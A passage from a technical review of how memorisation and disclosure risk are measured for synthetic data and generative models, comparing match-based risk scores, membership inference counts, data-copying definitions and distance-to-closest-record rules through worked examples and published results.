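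Fan and colleagues compared a generative adversarial network with PrivBayes, a statistical generator that satisfies differential privacy. On Adult, a table of census records, the network had a hitting rate of 0.30 per cent, while PrivBayes ranged from 0.49 per cent at its strictest privacy setting to 4.64 per cent at its loosest. On CovType, which describes plots of forest, the network had the higher rate, at 0.5 per cent compared with at most 0.07 per cent for PrivBayes. They explain that PrivBayes sorts numerical values into bins, so its numbers are seldom close to real ones. The difference on CovType is therefore weak evidence of which generator had memorised more.

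The meaning of the percentages is also somewhat unclear. The definition gives the share of training records that each output hits, but Fan and colleagues read 0.5 per cent as 25 of 5,000 outputs that hit at least one training record. This second quantity would not show whether an output had one real neighbour or a thousand.

### Forty outputs around one person

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 fall in the ball around Anna's training record and one falls, by chance, in the ball around Carla's. With T set to 1 for both women, Anna's match probability is 1/40 and Carla's is 1. The isolation score also ranks Carla higher, at 0.999 compared with 0.960 for Anna.

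Reversing the count does not help. Suppose the auditor scores each output by 1 divided by the number of real records near it, because an output with few real neighbours seems to point to a specific person. Ben's record is common, with 50 real records in its ball, including his own, while David's is an outlier with no other real record near it.

| What the model did | Score used | Value |
|---|---|---|
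| Put 40 of 1,000 outputs near Anna | 1 ÷ outputs near her | 0.025 |
| Put 1 of 1,000 outputs near Carla, by chance | 1 ÷ outputs near her | 1 |
| Copied Ben's record exactly | 1 ÷ real records near the output | 0.02 |
| Landed near David, by chance | 1 ÷ real records near the output | 1 |

In both pairs, the event that looks like copying gets the low score. The hitting rate, which uses the count itself rather than its inverse, has the opposite fault. In a training file of 10,000 records, an exact copy of Ben's record scores 0.5 per cent, and so does any ordinary output in the same crowded spot. An exact copy of David's record scores 0.01 per cent, although a copy would expose him more than anyone else.

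The formula fails here because it assumes an intruder who must guess which of c candidates is his target. Each extra candidate is another person he might pick by mistake, so more candidates make the target safer. The 40 outputs near Anna don't protect her in this way, because they don't represent other people. Copying produces clusters like this. If the model learned these outputs from her record, all 40 are rough versions of it, and an intruder who picks any of them learns approximately what she earns.

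Forty outputs near Anna's record could also occur because many people resemble her. They are alarming only if we would expect far fewer from the population alone, so the count needs a baseline as well as the right sign.

### Does identity disclosure arise at all?

One response to the missing link is to set identity risk aside. Hu and Bowen take this approach, as do Drechsler and Haensch. Quick and colleagues write that intruders cannot meaningfully match fully synthetic records to outside files, so they measure how well an intruder can guess instead. They add that the data still carry some risk. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, say the identity risk of such files is typically low because the records do not literally represent individuals, and they focus on how sensitive attributes can be guessed.

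*It does what it says on the tin* (2026) reports that people initially thought fully synthetic data fell outside the European definition of personal data, because nobody could relate the records to an identifiable individual. That view has since changed for data from models fitted to real people's records.

El Emam and colleagues answer that the argument assumes the generator has not overfitted. If it has, a synthetic record can correspond to a real person even though nobody assigned it to her. Overfitting comes in degrees, so even a partial correspondence may be too risky. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (2025) makes a similar point about simple synthetic files, where some identity risk can remain even when the reader knows that the data are synthetic. It recommends finding the synthetic records with a unique combination of identifying values and checking whether that combination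 is also unique in the original data. This comparison matters because simple synthetic files often contain a higher proportion of apparently identifying records than the real data do, and most of those are presumably accidents of random generation.

The two sides partly mean different things by identity disclosure. Hu and Bowen are right if it means finding the row that belongs to Anna, because no such row exists. But a generative model can cause identity disclosure if the term covers any row that reveals Anna's details because the model was trained on them. Pilgram and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a synthetic record matches a unique person's identifying values but has the wrong sensitive ones. The intruder has singled her out and may infer that she was in the data, but he learns nothing true about her diagnosis. They conclude that no current metric captures identity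 disclosure in the strict sense, and their panel emphasised membership and attribute disclosure. The dispute matters less than it seems for an audit of memorisation, since the auditor wants to know why the row is in the file, regardless of whom it belongs to.

### Replacing T with a match indicator

El Emam and colleagues keep the idea of identification but send it through the real sample. For each real record s, let I be 1 if at least one synthetic record has the same identifying values, and 0 otherwise. Let f be the number of people in the real sample who share those values and F the number in the whole population. With n people in the sample and N in the population, there are two risks:

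- an intruder picks someone he knows and looks for them in the data: (1/N) × the sum of I/f over the real sample
- an intruder picks a record and looks for its owner in the population: (1/n) × the sum of I/F over the real sample

The overall risk is the larger of the two. I replaces T, and the groups that protect a person now consist of real people.

In their small example, the population has eight people, of whom three are Japanese, three Hispanic, one North African and one European. The real sample has five, of whom one is Japanese, two Hispanic, one North African and one European. The synthetic file contains at least one record of each origin, so I is 1 for everybody. The first risk is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.5, and the second is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Matching the real sample against itself would also give 0.6, so synthesis does not lower the risk on this part of the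 measure.

The protection has to come from the sensitive values, so El Emam and colleagues count a match only if the intruder would learn something new from it. The North African earns $95,000 and the matching synthetic record shows $100,000, so the intruder learns something from that match. The intruder learns nothing true about the European's income, because he earns $70,000 and his synthetic counterpart earns $110,000. If the North African's match were the only one that passed this test, the risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

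In principle, the intruder learns something new when a person's true value is unusual and the synthetic value is close to it. They require this for at least 5 per cent of the sensitive variables. For a numerical variable such as income they first sort the real values into clusters, and the test is

(share of the sample in the person's cluster) × |true value − synthetic value| < 1.48 × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The right-hand side equals one standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. For someone whose cluster holds 1 per cent of the sample, the synthetic value can then be almost 100 standard deviations off and still pass. That errs on the side of caution, as they intended. But it means that for the most unusual people the test barely checks closeness, which is what an auditor looking for copies would most want to know.

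Another adjustment lowers the risk instead. Real data contain errors, in about 4 per cent of values for health data, and in past attacks intruders could confirm only 23 per cent of their suspected matches. Multiplying the risk by the probabilities of error-free data and a confirmed match would cut it heavily, so El Emam and colleagues set the discount factor halfway between 1 and the product of those probabilities. With nine identifying variables and average figures, the factor is about 0.58. The discount makes sense for a hospital worried about intruders, but an auditor can check every match against the training file and has no reason to apply it.

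The measure was tested on two health datasets, with decision trees generating the synthetic versions. The tests used a limit of 0.09, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada have suggested for publishing clinical trial data.

| Dataset | Real records used | Risk of the real data | Risk of the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospital discharges, 2007 | 64,490 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
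| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 20,045 | 0.034 | 0.009 |

An earlier attack on the Washington hospital data gives some support to the first of these figures. The attacker tried to identify 81 people and got 8 right, a rate of 0.099. This supports the counts of real people in the formula, but it doesn't test the match indicator I, because the attack was on the original data. For synthetic health records that follow patients over time, *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* reports both risks at about 0.0015, far below the same limit.

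Unlike T/c, this measure doesn't give Anna a lower score when the model puts more outputs near her. But her score should rise if it is meant to detect memorisation, and it stays the same because I is 1 whether one output matches her or 40 do.

### Allowing near matches

I equals 1 only when the identifying values match exactly. *SynQP* relaxes this by setting I to 1 when all the categories match and the numerical differences add up to less than a chosen tolerance. Its test population was 10,000 simulated people with diabetes data, of whom 7,000 served as training records. The table shows the risk for three generators. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network for tables, TVAE is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records, and the Gaussian copula is a simpler statistical model.

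| Generator | Exact match | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 | Tolerance 3 | Tolerance 3, minus the score of a random real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.247 | −0.063 |
| TVAE | 0.064 | 0.177 | 0.266 | 0.344 | +0.052 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.046 | 0.131 | 0.194 | 0.245 | −0.040 |

All three generators stay below the 0.09 limit with exact matching but exceed it at a tolerance of 1. The limit comes from work on real records, where a match means identical values. It has no obvious meaning when the auditor can raise the score fivefold by increasing the tolerance.

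The last column is more informative because it subtracts the score that a fresh random sample of real people gets when matched against the training records in the same way. At a tolerance of 3, CTGAN and the copula match the training records less often than this sample does, so their high raw scores are not evidence of copying. Only TVAE exceeds the baseline, and *SynQP* attributes this to gross overfitting of certain rows. The comparison is rough because each generator produced 10,000 records and the random sample had only 3,000, which gave the generators more chances to match.

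*SynQP* also changes what the formula counts. El Emam and colleagues define f as a count of people in the real sample, and N and F as counts in the population. *SynQP* describes N and F as counts in the real dataset and f as a count in the synthetic one. Under that definition, 40 synthetic records that share Anna's identifying values reduce her term in the first risk to 1/40, so that half of the formula has the original fault again.

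### An intruder who knows everyone else

Reiter, Wang and Zhang (2014), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disclosure Risks for Multiply Imputed, Synthetic Data*, do without matching altogether. Their intruder knows every record in the confidential file except one, and also knows how the agency made the synthetic data. He does not look for the missing person's row. He asks what her values must have been for the model to produce the file he sees:

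p(her values are y | synthetic data, everyone else) ∝ p(synthetic data | y, everyone else) × p(y | everyone else)

For each possible y, the intruder adds a person with those values to the records he knows, refits the model and calculates how probable the released files would be. His best guess is the y that makes them most probable. This method doesn't need T, a radius or a row that belongs to the target, so it applies to fully synthetic data.

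The test uses the file with four yes-or-no variables in which one person out of 1,000 has the combination (0, 0, 0, 0). The intruder starts by giving each of the 16 combinations a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625. The agency releases five synthetic files. Two of the four generators draw from the observed frequencies after adding a few imaginary people to every combination. The other two use regressions that leave out some of the interactions between variables.

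| Generator | Probability the intruder gives the true combination | Highest probability he gives a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, plus 0.0001 of a person per combination | 1 | 0 |
| Frequencies, plus 1 person per combination | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| Regressions without three-way interactions | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| Regressions without two-way interactions | 0.070 | 0.077 |

The first two rows show why counting outputs alone is misleading. Adding one imaginary person per combination nearly doubles the expected number of synthetic records at (0, 0, 0, 0), from about one per file to about two. Yet the intruder goes from certainty to almost complete ignorance, because identification depends on how the real person's presence changes the output, and about one such record would now appear even if she had never been in the data.

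Reiter and colleagues also applied the method to a partially synthetic version of the youth survey. Before seeing any synthetic data, an intruder who knew everyone else's records could correctly guess the institution and race of 445 of the 2,562 youths. After seeing five synthetic files, the intruder could correctly guess 471. Reporting only the second figure would put the risk at 18 per cent, although the release added about one percentage point. The risk also tended to rise with the number of files released, whereas 1/c falls as outputs accumulate.

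Few intruders know all but one of the records, and Reiter and colleagues present the result as a kind of upper bound, so a high value need not block a release. Computation is the greater obstacle, because the agency must refit the model for every candidate value of every person. This is easy with 16 combinations but, by their account, infeasible for a full synthesis of the youth survey's 23 variables. They suggest testing only values close to the true one and stopping once enough of them are more probable than it. Even this is infeasible for a large neural network, which can be very expensive to fit even once. A generative adversarial network also provides no formula for the probability of its output, so an auditor can only draw records from it and count them.

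## How can a count around a training record show copying?

The 40 outputs near Anna lowered her match probability because the formula divides by their number. To make copying raise her score instead, an auditor can use the number itself, as a share of all outputs. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, built a membership inference attack on this share. Their Monte Carlo attack draws n outputs from the model, fixes a radius r and gives each target x the score

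score(x) = (outputs within distance r of x) ÷ n

The score estimates how likely the model's next output is to fall in the ball. The attacker guesses that the targets with the highest scores were in the training data. The attack doesn't require a link between outputs and people, and it works on any model that produces outputs on request. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still describes it among the attacks on synthetic data.

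### What the raw count achieved

Hilprecht and colleagues tested the attack on small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained each model on only 6,000 pictures, to provoke overfitting, and usually generated a million pictures from it. The attacker received 100 training pictures and 100 others, and labelled the 100 with the highest scores as training pictures. About 60 per cent of those labels were right when the model was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures. Guessing would get 50 per cent right.

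A second version of the attack suits a regulator who suspects that a company used someone's dataset without permission. The regulator knows which pictures belong together and only has to identify which group of 100 came from the training data. This worked almost every time against the autoencoder, because it combines the weak signals from all 100 pictures.

The radius mattered a great deal. One rule set the radius so that a fixed percentage of all target-output pairs lay within it. The other set it to the median distance between a target and its nearest output. The table shows how often the regulator chose the right group.

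| Radius | Variational autoencoder | Generative adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 1% of pairs | 58.5% | 51.6% |
| Closest 0.1% of pairs | 95.5% | 59.7% |
| Closest 0.01% of pairs | 91.8% | 71.9% |
| Median distance to the nearest output | 99.8% | 74.8% |

With the median rule, half of the targets have at least one output in their ball and half have none. The attacker labels the first half as training pictures, whether their balls hold one output or 50. The most successful version of the count therefore depends only on the distance between a target and its nearest output.

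Small balls also need many outputs. With the 1 per cent radius, accuracy stopped improving at 10,000 outputs, but with the 0.1 per cent radius it was still rising at a million. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, say that a related attack based on distances to the outputs needs around 100,000 outputs for an AUC close to 0.60, and that the Monte Carlo attack needs about as many. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random training record above a random holdout record, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

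The attack weakened quickly as the training data grew. When the training set increased from 6,000 pictures to 24,000, the attack's accuracy against the autoencoder fell to 51 per cent for single pictures and 58 per cent for groups. The attack also did poorly on colour photographs, where the models produced only blurs. Against the adversarial network, the count was right about 51 per cent of the time for single photographs. Yet an attacker who could query that model's second network, which is trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, was right 98 per cent of the time. A low count is therefore weak evidence of what a model has retained internally.

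### Crowded places

A raw count can also be high because similar records are common in the population, not because the model copied one. Suppose the agency held Emil's record out of the training data and included David's. The ball around Emil contains 4 per cent of the population, and a good model puts 40 of its 1,000 outputs there. The ball around David contains only one person in 10,000, and the model puts 5 of its outputs there. Emil scores 0.040 and David 0.005, so the attacker wrongly picks Emil as the one in the training data. But Emil's ball holds the number of outputs expected from its share of the population, while David's holds 50 times the expected number.

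*Risk In Context* (2025) describes two later attacks, DOMIAS and DPI, which divide the density of synthetic records near the target by the density there of a reference dataset from the same population. DPI takes the target's nearest neighbours from both datasets and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on 48 tables and nine kinds of generator. DPI was often among the best, but no attack was best in every case, so they recommend running several and reporting the worst result.

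### A definition with a baseline

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, made the comparison with the population part of the definition of copying. Let p(B) be the probability that a new person from the population falls in a ball B, and q(B) the probability that a new output of the model does. The auditor chooses two numbers, λ above 1 and γ between 0 and 1. An output x′ is then a (λ, γ)-copy of a training record x if some ball B centred on x meets three conditions:

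- x′ lies in B
- q(B) ≥ λ · p(B)
- p(B) ≤ γ

The second condition requires the ball's share of the model's outputs to be at least λ times its share of the population. The third keeps the ball small. Without it, a model that put 80 per cent of its outputs in a town with 4 per cent of the population would count as copying at λ = 20, even if no output resembled anyone in particular.

γ limits a ball's radius by the share of people inside it, rather than by a fixed distance in years or thousands of income. With γ = 0.00025, a ball may hold at most one person in 4,000, so it must be narrow in crowded Harbour but can be wide around David. Any ball that meets the conditions will do, so each record gets its own radius.

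The *data-copy rate* is the share of all outputs that are copies of some training record. A model that outputs random training records has a rate of 1, at least when the variables are continuous. A model that matches the population exactly has a rate of 0, even if some of its outputs closely resemble real people.

The definition depends only on the model's output distribution, not on how the model works. A kernel density estimator, for example, stores every training record and places a small bump of probability on each. It can copy heavily when there are few records and the bumps are separate, but with enough records and suitably narrow bumps, the bumps merge into the population's density and the copying disappears.

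### Estimating the population near one record

An auditor can estimate q(B) by drawing outputs from the model, but must estimate p(B) from the training records alone. The relevant balls are so small that they often contain no training record except the target's own. In a file of 2,000 records, counting that one record gives an estimate of 0.0005 for p(B), twice the γ above, so direct counting would rule out every ball.

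Bhattacharjee and colleagues count in a larger ball and scale the result down. If the population is smooth enough, then at small distances

p(ball of radius r) ≈ p(ball of radius R) × (r/R)ᵏ

Here k is usually the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the data really vary. If the records lie along a line, halving the radius halves the share of people inside. On a surface the share falls to a quarter, and with k = 5 it falls to 1/32.

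To estimate k, one finds the radius that holds some number of training records and the radius that holds twice as many. Then k is 1 ÷ log₂(larger radius ÷ smaller radius), rounded to a whole number. If the radius must grow by 15 per cent to hold twice as many records, k is 5. A wrong k can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a large sample of outputs.
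2. Around each training record, consider every radius at which the ball reaches another output. At each radius, calculate the share of outputs inside and estimate p. If the ball holds enough training records, use their share. Otherwise, scale down from the smallest ball that does.
3. Discard the radii where p exceeds γ. From the rest, keep the largest at which the share of outputs is at least λ times p.
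4. Draw a fresh sample of outputs. The share that lands in at least one of the chosen balls is the estimated data-copy rate.

### One ball, worked through

Take λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025, and suppose that 10 of 10,000 training records lie within distance 1 of a target. The ball of radius 1 then holds about 0.001 of the population, four times more than γ allows. With k = 5, the ball of radius 0.3 holds

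p ≈ 0.001 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0000024

The auditor draws 100,000 outputs and finds 12 in this smaller ball, so q is about 0.00012. The same number of draws from the population would put about 0.25 there on average. The ratio is about 49, which is above 20, so the algorithm flags the record.

The larger ball, with radius 1, would have hidden the cluster, because a good model would put about 100 outputs there and a dozen more would look like ordinary variation. The estimate rests on only ten training records, so chance could easily shift it by a third, but the ratio would still be well above 20.

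Flags that rest on one or two outputs are less reliable. A single output within 0.21 of this target would give a ratio of about 24 and flag the record too. Even a perfect model would cause about one training record in 20 to be flagged by chance, or about 500 people in a file of 10,000. This is because every record has a ball around it small enough that the auditor expects only 0.05 outputs inside, and about one time in 20 an output lands there anyway. Drawing more outputs shrinks the ball but doesn't change those odds.

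These accidents barely affect the data-copy rate, because the balls are so small that the fresh sample in step 4 almost always misses them. But they matter to an auditor who wants to name the people a model has memorised. The auditor can check each flagged ball separately against a second batch of outputs. A ball that contained 12 outputs because of copying should contain about 12 again, while one that contained a single output by chance will nearly always be empty.

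### The half-moons test

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their algorithm with a test that Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta published in 2020. The older test pairs every output with every record in a set of fresh real records, and counts how often the output is closer to the training data than the fresh record is. If that happens in far more than half of the pairs, the test reports copying.

That comparison can miss copying when a model copies some records and fits the rest badly, because the bad outputs lie too far from the training data and offset the copies. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divided the data into clusters and tested each separately.

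The comparison used the standard half-moons toy dataset, in which points are scattered around two interlocking crescents, with 2,000 training points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a generator that, with a set probability, copied one of 20 particular training points and moved it by at most 0.02. Otherwise it drew a new point from the true distribution and moved it by up to 0.25, which blurred the crescents. They set λ to 20 and γ to 0.00025 and generated 200,000 outputs.

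The table gives P-values, each the median of ten runs. A P-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model were not copying, so a small P-value is evidence of copying.

| Method | Perfect generator | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2020 test, whole dataset | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
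| 2020 test, 5 clusters | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 2020 test, 10 clusters | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 2020 test, 20 clusters | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The new algorithm detected every level of copying, but the older test missed copying at the 10 and 20 per cent levels however many clusters it used. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the older test with 20 clusters would also have wrongly flagged the perfect generator as copying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that threshold but record this result and two others below 0.05 as "no", so they seem to have used a stricter one.

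The comparison somewhat favoured the newer test, because the generator was designed to exploit the older test's weakness. The data, with only two dimensions and 2,000 points, were also much easier to test than a real table. The P-values show only that the algorithm detected copying, not whether it estimated a rate near 10 per cent when 10 per cent of the outputs were copies.

### All radii at once

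Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, avoid choosing a radius by adding up the excess over all of them. For each radius r, they find the share of outputs that lie within r of any training record, G(r), and the share of fresh real records that do, H(r). The score is

∫ max(G(r) − H(r), 0) dr ÷ ∫ (1 − H(r)) dr

The numerator adds up the excess wherever outputs cluster around training records more than fresh records from the population do. The denominator is the average distance from a fresh record to its nearest training record. A model that outputs only training records scores 1, and a model that matches the population scores 0. If 1 per cent of the outputs are exact copies and the rest match the population, the score is 0.01.

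In the 2020 test, distant outputs at large radii could cancel an excess at small ones. Taking the maximum with zero prevents this. Distant outputs can still weaken the excess, because a badly fitted model has fewer outputs at every distance apart from its copies. In one experiment, Chen and Slepčev trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on 30 simple pictures. It needed about 30,000 passes through the training data to produce accurate pictures, after which the memorisation score rose rapidly.

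On handwritten digits, another diffusion model scored 0 in all five runs, but its outputs lay farther from the training pictures than real test pictures did. Chen and Slepčev read this as a sign that the model had not learned the distribution well. An auditor should therefore look at both curves as well as the score, since a model that scores 0 may still be a poor one.

The score also describes the whole file. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are exact copies, the score is about 0.01 whether they reproduce 100 different people or Anna 100 times. An auditor can use it to detect copying, but still needs a ball around each person to find out who was copied.

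### How many outputs to draw

If a particular output has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in m draws is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. An auditor needs about 3/s draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, or about 300,000 draws if its probability is 1 in 100,000. If a ball is still empty after 100,000 draws, outputs could plausibly land in it as often as 3 times in 100,000.

A single copy could be luck. The auditor would need 1.2 million draws to expect the worked example's 12 outputs from a picture copied this rarely. Rare copies still matter for a popular service, because a model that produces ten million pictures would output this one about 100 times.

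Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the supply of outputs as unlimited, since drawing them takes only computation and no new data. But Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, call the required sampling intractable for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator with an enormous training set. Each position is reasonable for some models. Hilprecht and colleagues' attacks took about seven minutes each on a rented machine that cost 90 cents an hour. But a diffusion model needs dozens of steps for each picture, and at one second per picture, 300,000 pictures would take three and a half days. The auditor can, however, use the same batch for every training record.

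A prompt can reduce the number of draws needed by steering the model towards the target. Pang and Wang give the model the target picture's caption and measure how closely the generated pictures resemble the target. They tested this on Stable Diffusion after further training on 100 captioned faces, a set small enough to encourage memorisation. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.93, while an older attack based on the nearest output reached 0.50 with the limited number of pictures available.

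Prompting also changes the baseline. If a caption fits one picture in 1,000, prompting with it could raise q(B) a thousandfold without any copying. An auditor who prompts the model with a caption must therefore compare its outputs with other real pictures that fit that caption.

### Copies the definition misses

The definition excludes reproductions of any item that makes up too large a share of the population. Suppose one painting accounts for 0.1 per cent of the pictures on the web. Every ball around it holds at least 0.1 per cent of the population, which is more than a γ of 0.00025 allows, so no output can count as a copy of it. Ross and colleagues call this kind of reproduction data-driven memorisation and point out that even a correctly fitted model will do it. Excluding it makes sense when testing for overfitting, but not when a painter wants to know whether the model reproduces their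 work.

Repeated entries in the training file cause a related problem, because the algorithm estimates the population from that file. If a clerical error enters Anna's record 50 times, those entries can make the area around her record look crowded and hide the copies the model makes of it. An auditor can avoid this by removing repeated entries before estimating p, or by estimating p from holdout records instead.

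Ross and colleagues also object that distance misses partial copies. A generator may reproduce the layout of a training picture but change its colours, so that the result is far from the original in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. They propose instead to measure the number of directions in which the model's outputs can vary near a given picture. Too few directions suggest memorisation, even if no output lies close to the original.

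Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their definition. A generator that printed its colour training photographs in black and white would go undetected, however faithfully it copied them. Copying would also go undetected in the table whose maker adds ten years to everyone's age, because Anna's row would show a woman of 44 and fall outside any small ball around her real record.

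## How close is too close for a single generated record?

Counting outputs around a training record takes a large supply of outputs. An auditor may instead have a single picture or table row and want to know whether the model copied it from someone. The obvious measure is the distance from that output, y, to the nearest training record:

DCR(y) = the smallest distance d(y, x) over all training records x

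The *distance to closest record*, or DCR, is the radius of the smallest ball around an output that reaches a training record, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a radius. The output (33, 42) in the fully synthetic file is nearest to Anna, at (34, 41), so its DCR is about 1.4.

A DCR of 0 means an exact match, but it doesn't prove copying. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, point out that real files contain duplicates, so a faithful synthetic file should match some real records. Even a random generator will eventually produce any given record. They also warn against deleting the matches. If a very large synthetic file contains every plausible combination of values close to Anna's except her own, the gap shows that she was in the training data.

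Summary statistics for a whole file can hide copies. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from a company that makes synthetic data software, reports that some users quote the median distance to closest record (DCR) and others the 5th percentile. In a file of 10,000 outputs, 500 lie below the 5th percentile, so a dozen exact copies would barely change that percentile.

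### Four rules and one harmless output

To judge whether a distance of 1.4 is short or long, the auditor has to compare it with something. Four common rules use the data to set that comparison. In the table, d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the output to its nearest and second-nearest training records.

| Rule | An output is too close if | What serves as the radius | Result for (33, 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
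| Nearest-neighbour ratio | d₁ ÷ d₂ < 1/3 | a third of d₂ | 1.4 ÷ 16.3 = 0.09 |
| ε-identifiability | it is closer to some training record than that record's nearest real neighbour is | each training record's distance to its nearest neighbour | 1.4 < 17.1 |
| Authenticity | the same, checking only the training record nearest to the output | that one record's distance to its nearest neighbour | 1.4 ≤ 17.1 |
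| Holdout share | it is closer to the nearest training record than to the nearest holdout record | the distance to the nearest holdout record | 1.4 < 2.2 |

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio rule with a cut-off of 1/3 taken from earlier work. Yoon, Drumright and van der Schaar (2020) proposed ε-identifiability, under which a file passes if the flagged share stays below a limit ε. This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) defines authenticity as the share of outputs that the model invented rather than copied. The holdout share comes from Platzer and Reutterer.

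The output breaks all four rules, although it resembles Anna only by chance. With four training records, real people are so far apart that any output near one of them looks memorised. Emil's record, in the last row, is nearly as close to the output even though it was not in the training data, which suggests that the resemblance to Anna is a coincidence.

### What a perfect model would score

A file of four records is an extreme example, but the rules also flag outputs in large files that the model did not memorise. Suppose a model's distribution matches the population's exactly, and the density barely changes over the short distances involved.

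Under the ratio rule, the chance that the nearest training record lies within a third of d₂ is then (1/3)ᵏ, where k is the intrinsic dimension. This is 11 per cent for k = 2, 0.4 per cent for k = 5 and about 1 in 59,000 for k = 10. The same cut-off therefore produces many false alarms in a simple table and almost none in pictures that vary in many directions. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) flags an output when 1.82 · d₁ < d₂, a ratio below 0.55. With k = 5, that would flag 5 per cent of a perfect model's outputs, twelve times as many as a cut-off of 1/3.

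Authenticity does much worse. It flags an output when the output and its nearest training record are each other's nearest neighbours. A perfect model's output is like one more person from the same population, and people are often their nearest neighbour's nearest neighbour. The chance of this is two thirds if the records lie along a line and 62 per cent if they lie on a surface, and it falls towards one half as the dimension rises. A larger training file doesn't lower the chance, because the distance from the output to its nearest record shrinks along with the distances between records.

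Alaa and colleagues assume that, with a large training set, an invented output will not meet the rule. They take one generator's score of 0.4 to mean that 60 per cent of patients may have had personal information exposed, but a model that copied nobody could score about the same. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) reports a pattern that fits this. Across generators, authenticity and the share of real records with an output nearby had a nearly constant sum, so generators that covered the real data better scored lower on authenticity.

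The rule does catch wholesale copying. Alaa and colleagues applied it to the 16 entries in a competition to synthesise intensive-care records. The winning entry had only added random noise to the real records, and it scored among the least authentic.

Descriptions of ε-identifiability differ on what to count. The formula in Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, counts training records:

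I = (training records with an output closer than their nearest real neighbour) ÷ (all training records)

*Approximate, Adapt, Anonymize (3A)* (2023) instead describes the measure as a percentage of outputs. If twelve outputs are close to Anna's record, the formula counts one record, while this description counts twelve outputs.

A perfect model's score under the formula depends on how many outputs it produces. A training record's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 other training records or the m outputs, so the expected score is m ÷ (m + n − 1). This is about 0.5 when the synthetic and training files are the same size, and about 0.91 when the synthetic file is ten times larger. A synthetic file the same size as the training file can meet a limit of 0.1 only if its outputs are farther from the training records than new people's records would be.

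The version that counts outputs can also overstate identifiability where outputs are dense. *Privacy-Aware Time Series Synthesis via Public Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a model whose outputs cluster at the centre of the data. No single person has much influence on such a model, yet it scores as highly identifiable if someone's record lies there.

The choice of distance affects all of these comparisons. According to *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026), the generator that Yoon and colleagues built around their measure gives more weight to variables on which people differ little. A mismatch on such a variable greatly increases the distance between two records.

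### Copies that the rules miss

Three of the four rules fail when a record is duplicated in the training data. Suppose a clerical error enters Anna's record twice. The output (33, 42) is now 1.4 from both entries, so its ratio is 1, well above the cut-off. Anna's nearest real neighbour is her own second entry, at distance 0, so ε-identifiability and authenticity no longer flag the output either. This failure matters because a model trains on a repeated record more often and is presumably more likely to memorise it.

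Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicates from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before applying the ratio rule. They deleted pictures within a distance of 35 of each other in the compressed form their model works with. The rule then flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the model's outputs. They say this result is no general guarantee against memorisation.

The rules also apply only to outputs that someone has sampled. Verma and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 4,096 small pictures of faces and saved it at several stages. At one stage, the ratio rule flagged 0.1 per cent of its outputs. They then added a little noise to each output, had the model remove it, and repeated this 500 times. The flagged share rose above 30 per cent. At an earlier stage, the rule flagged no outputs, yet the same process still recovered training pictures. The model had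 already stored those pictures, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

Some developers use a closeness rule to filter outputs. Yavo and colleagues draw a ball around each real record, extending to its nearest real neighbour, and replace the worst of the outputs inside these balls until few enough remain. This guarantees good scores on distance measures, but Platzer and Reutterer's warning about deleted matches also applies. A strict filter leaves an empty region around every training record, and an attacker with enough outputs could look for these regions. In Yavo and colleagues' tests, moderate filtering improved the distance scores but left the success of attacks that guess a person's attributes largely unchanged.

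### Comparing with holdout records

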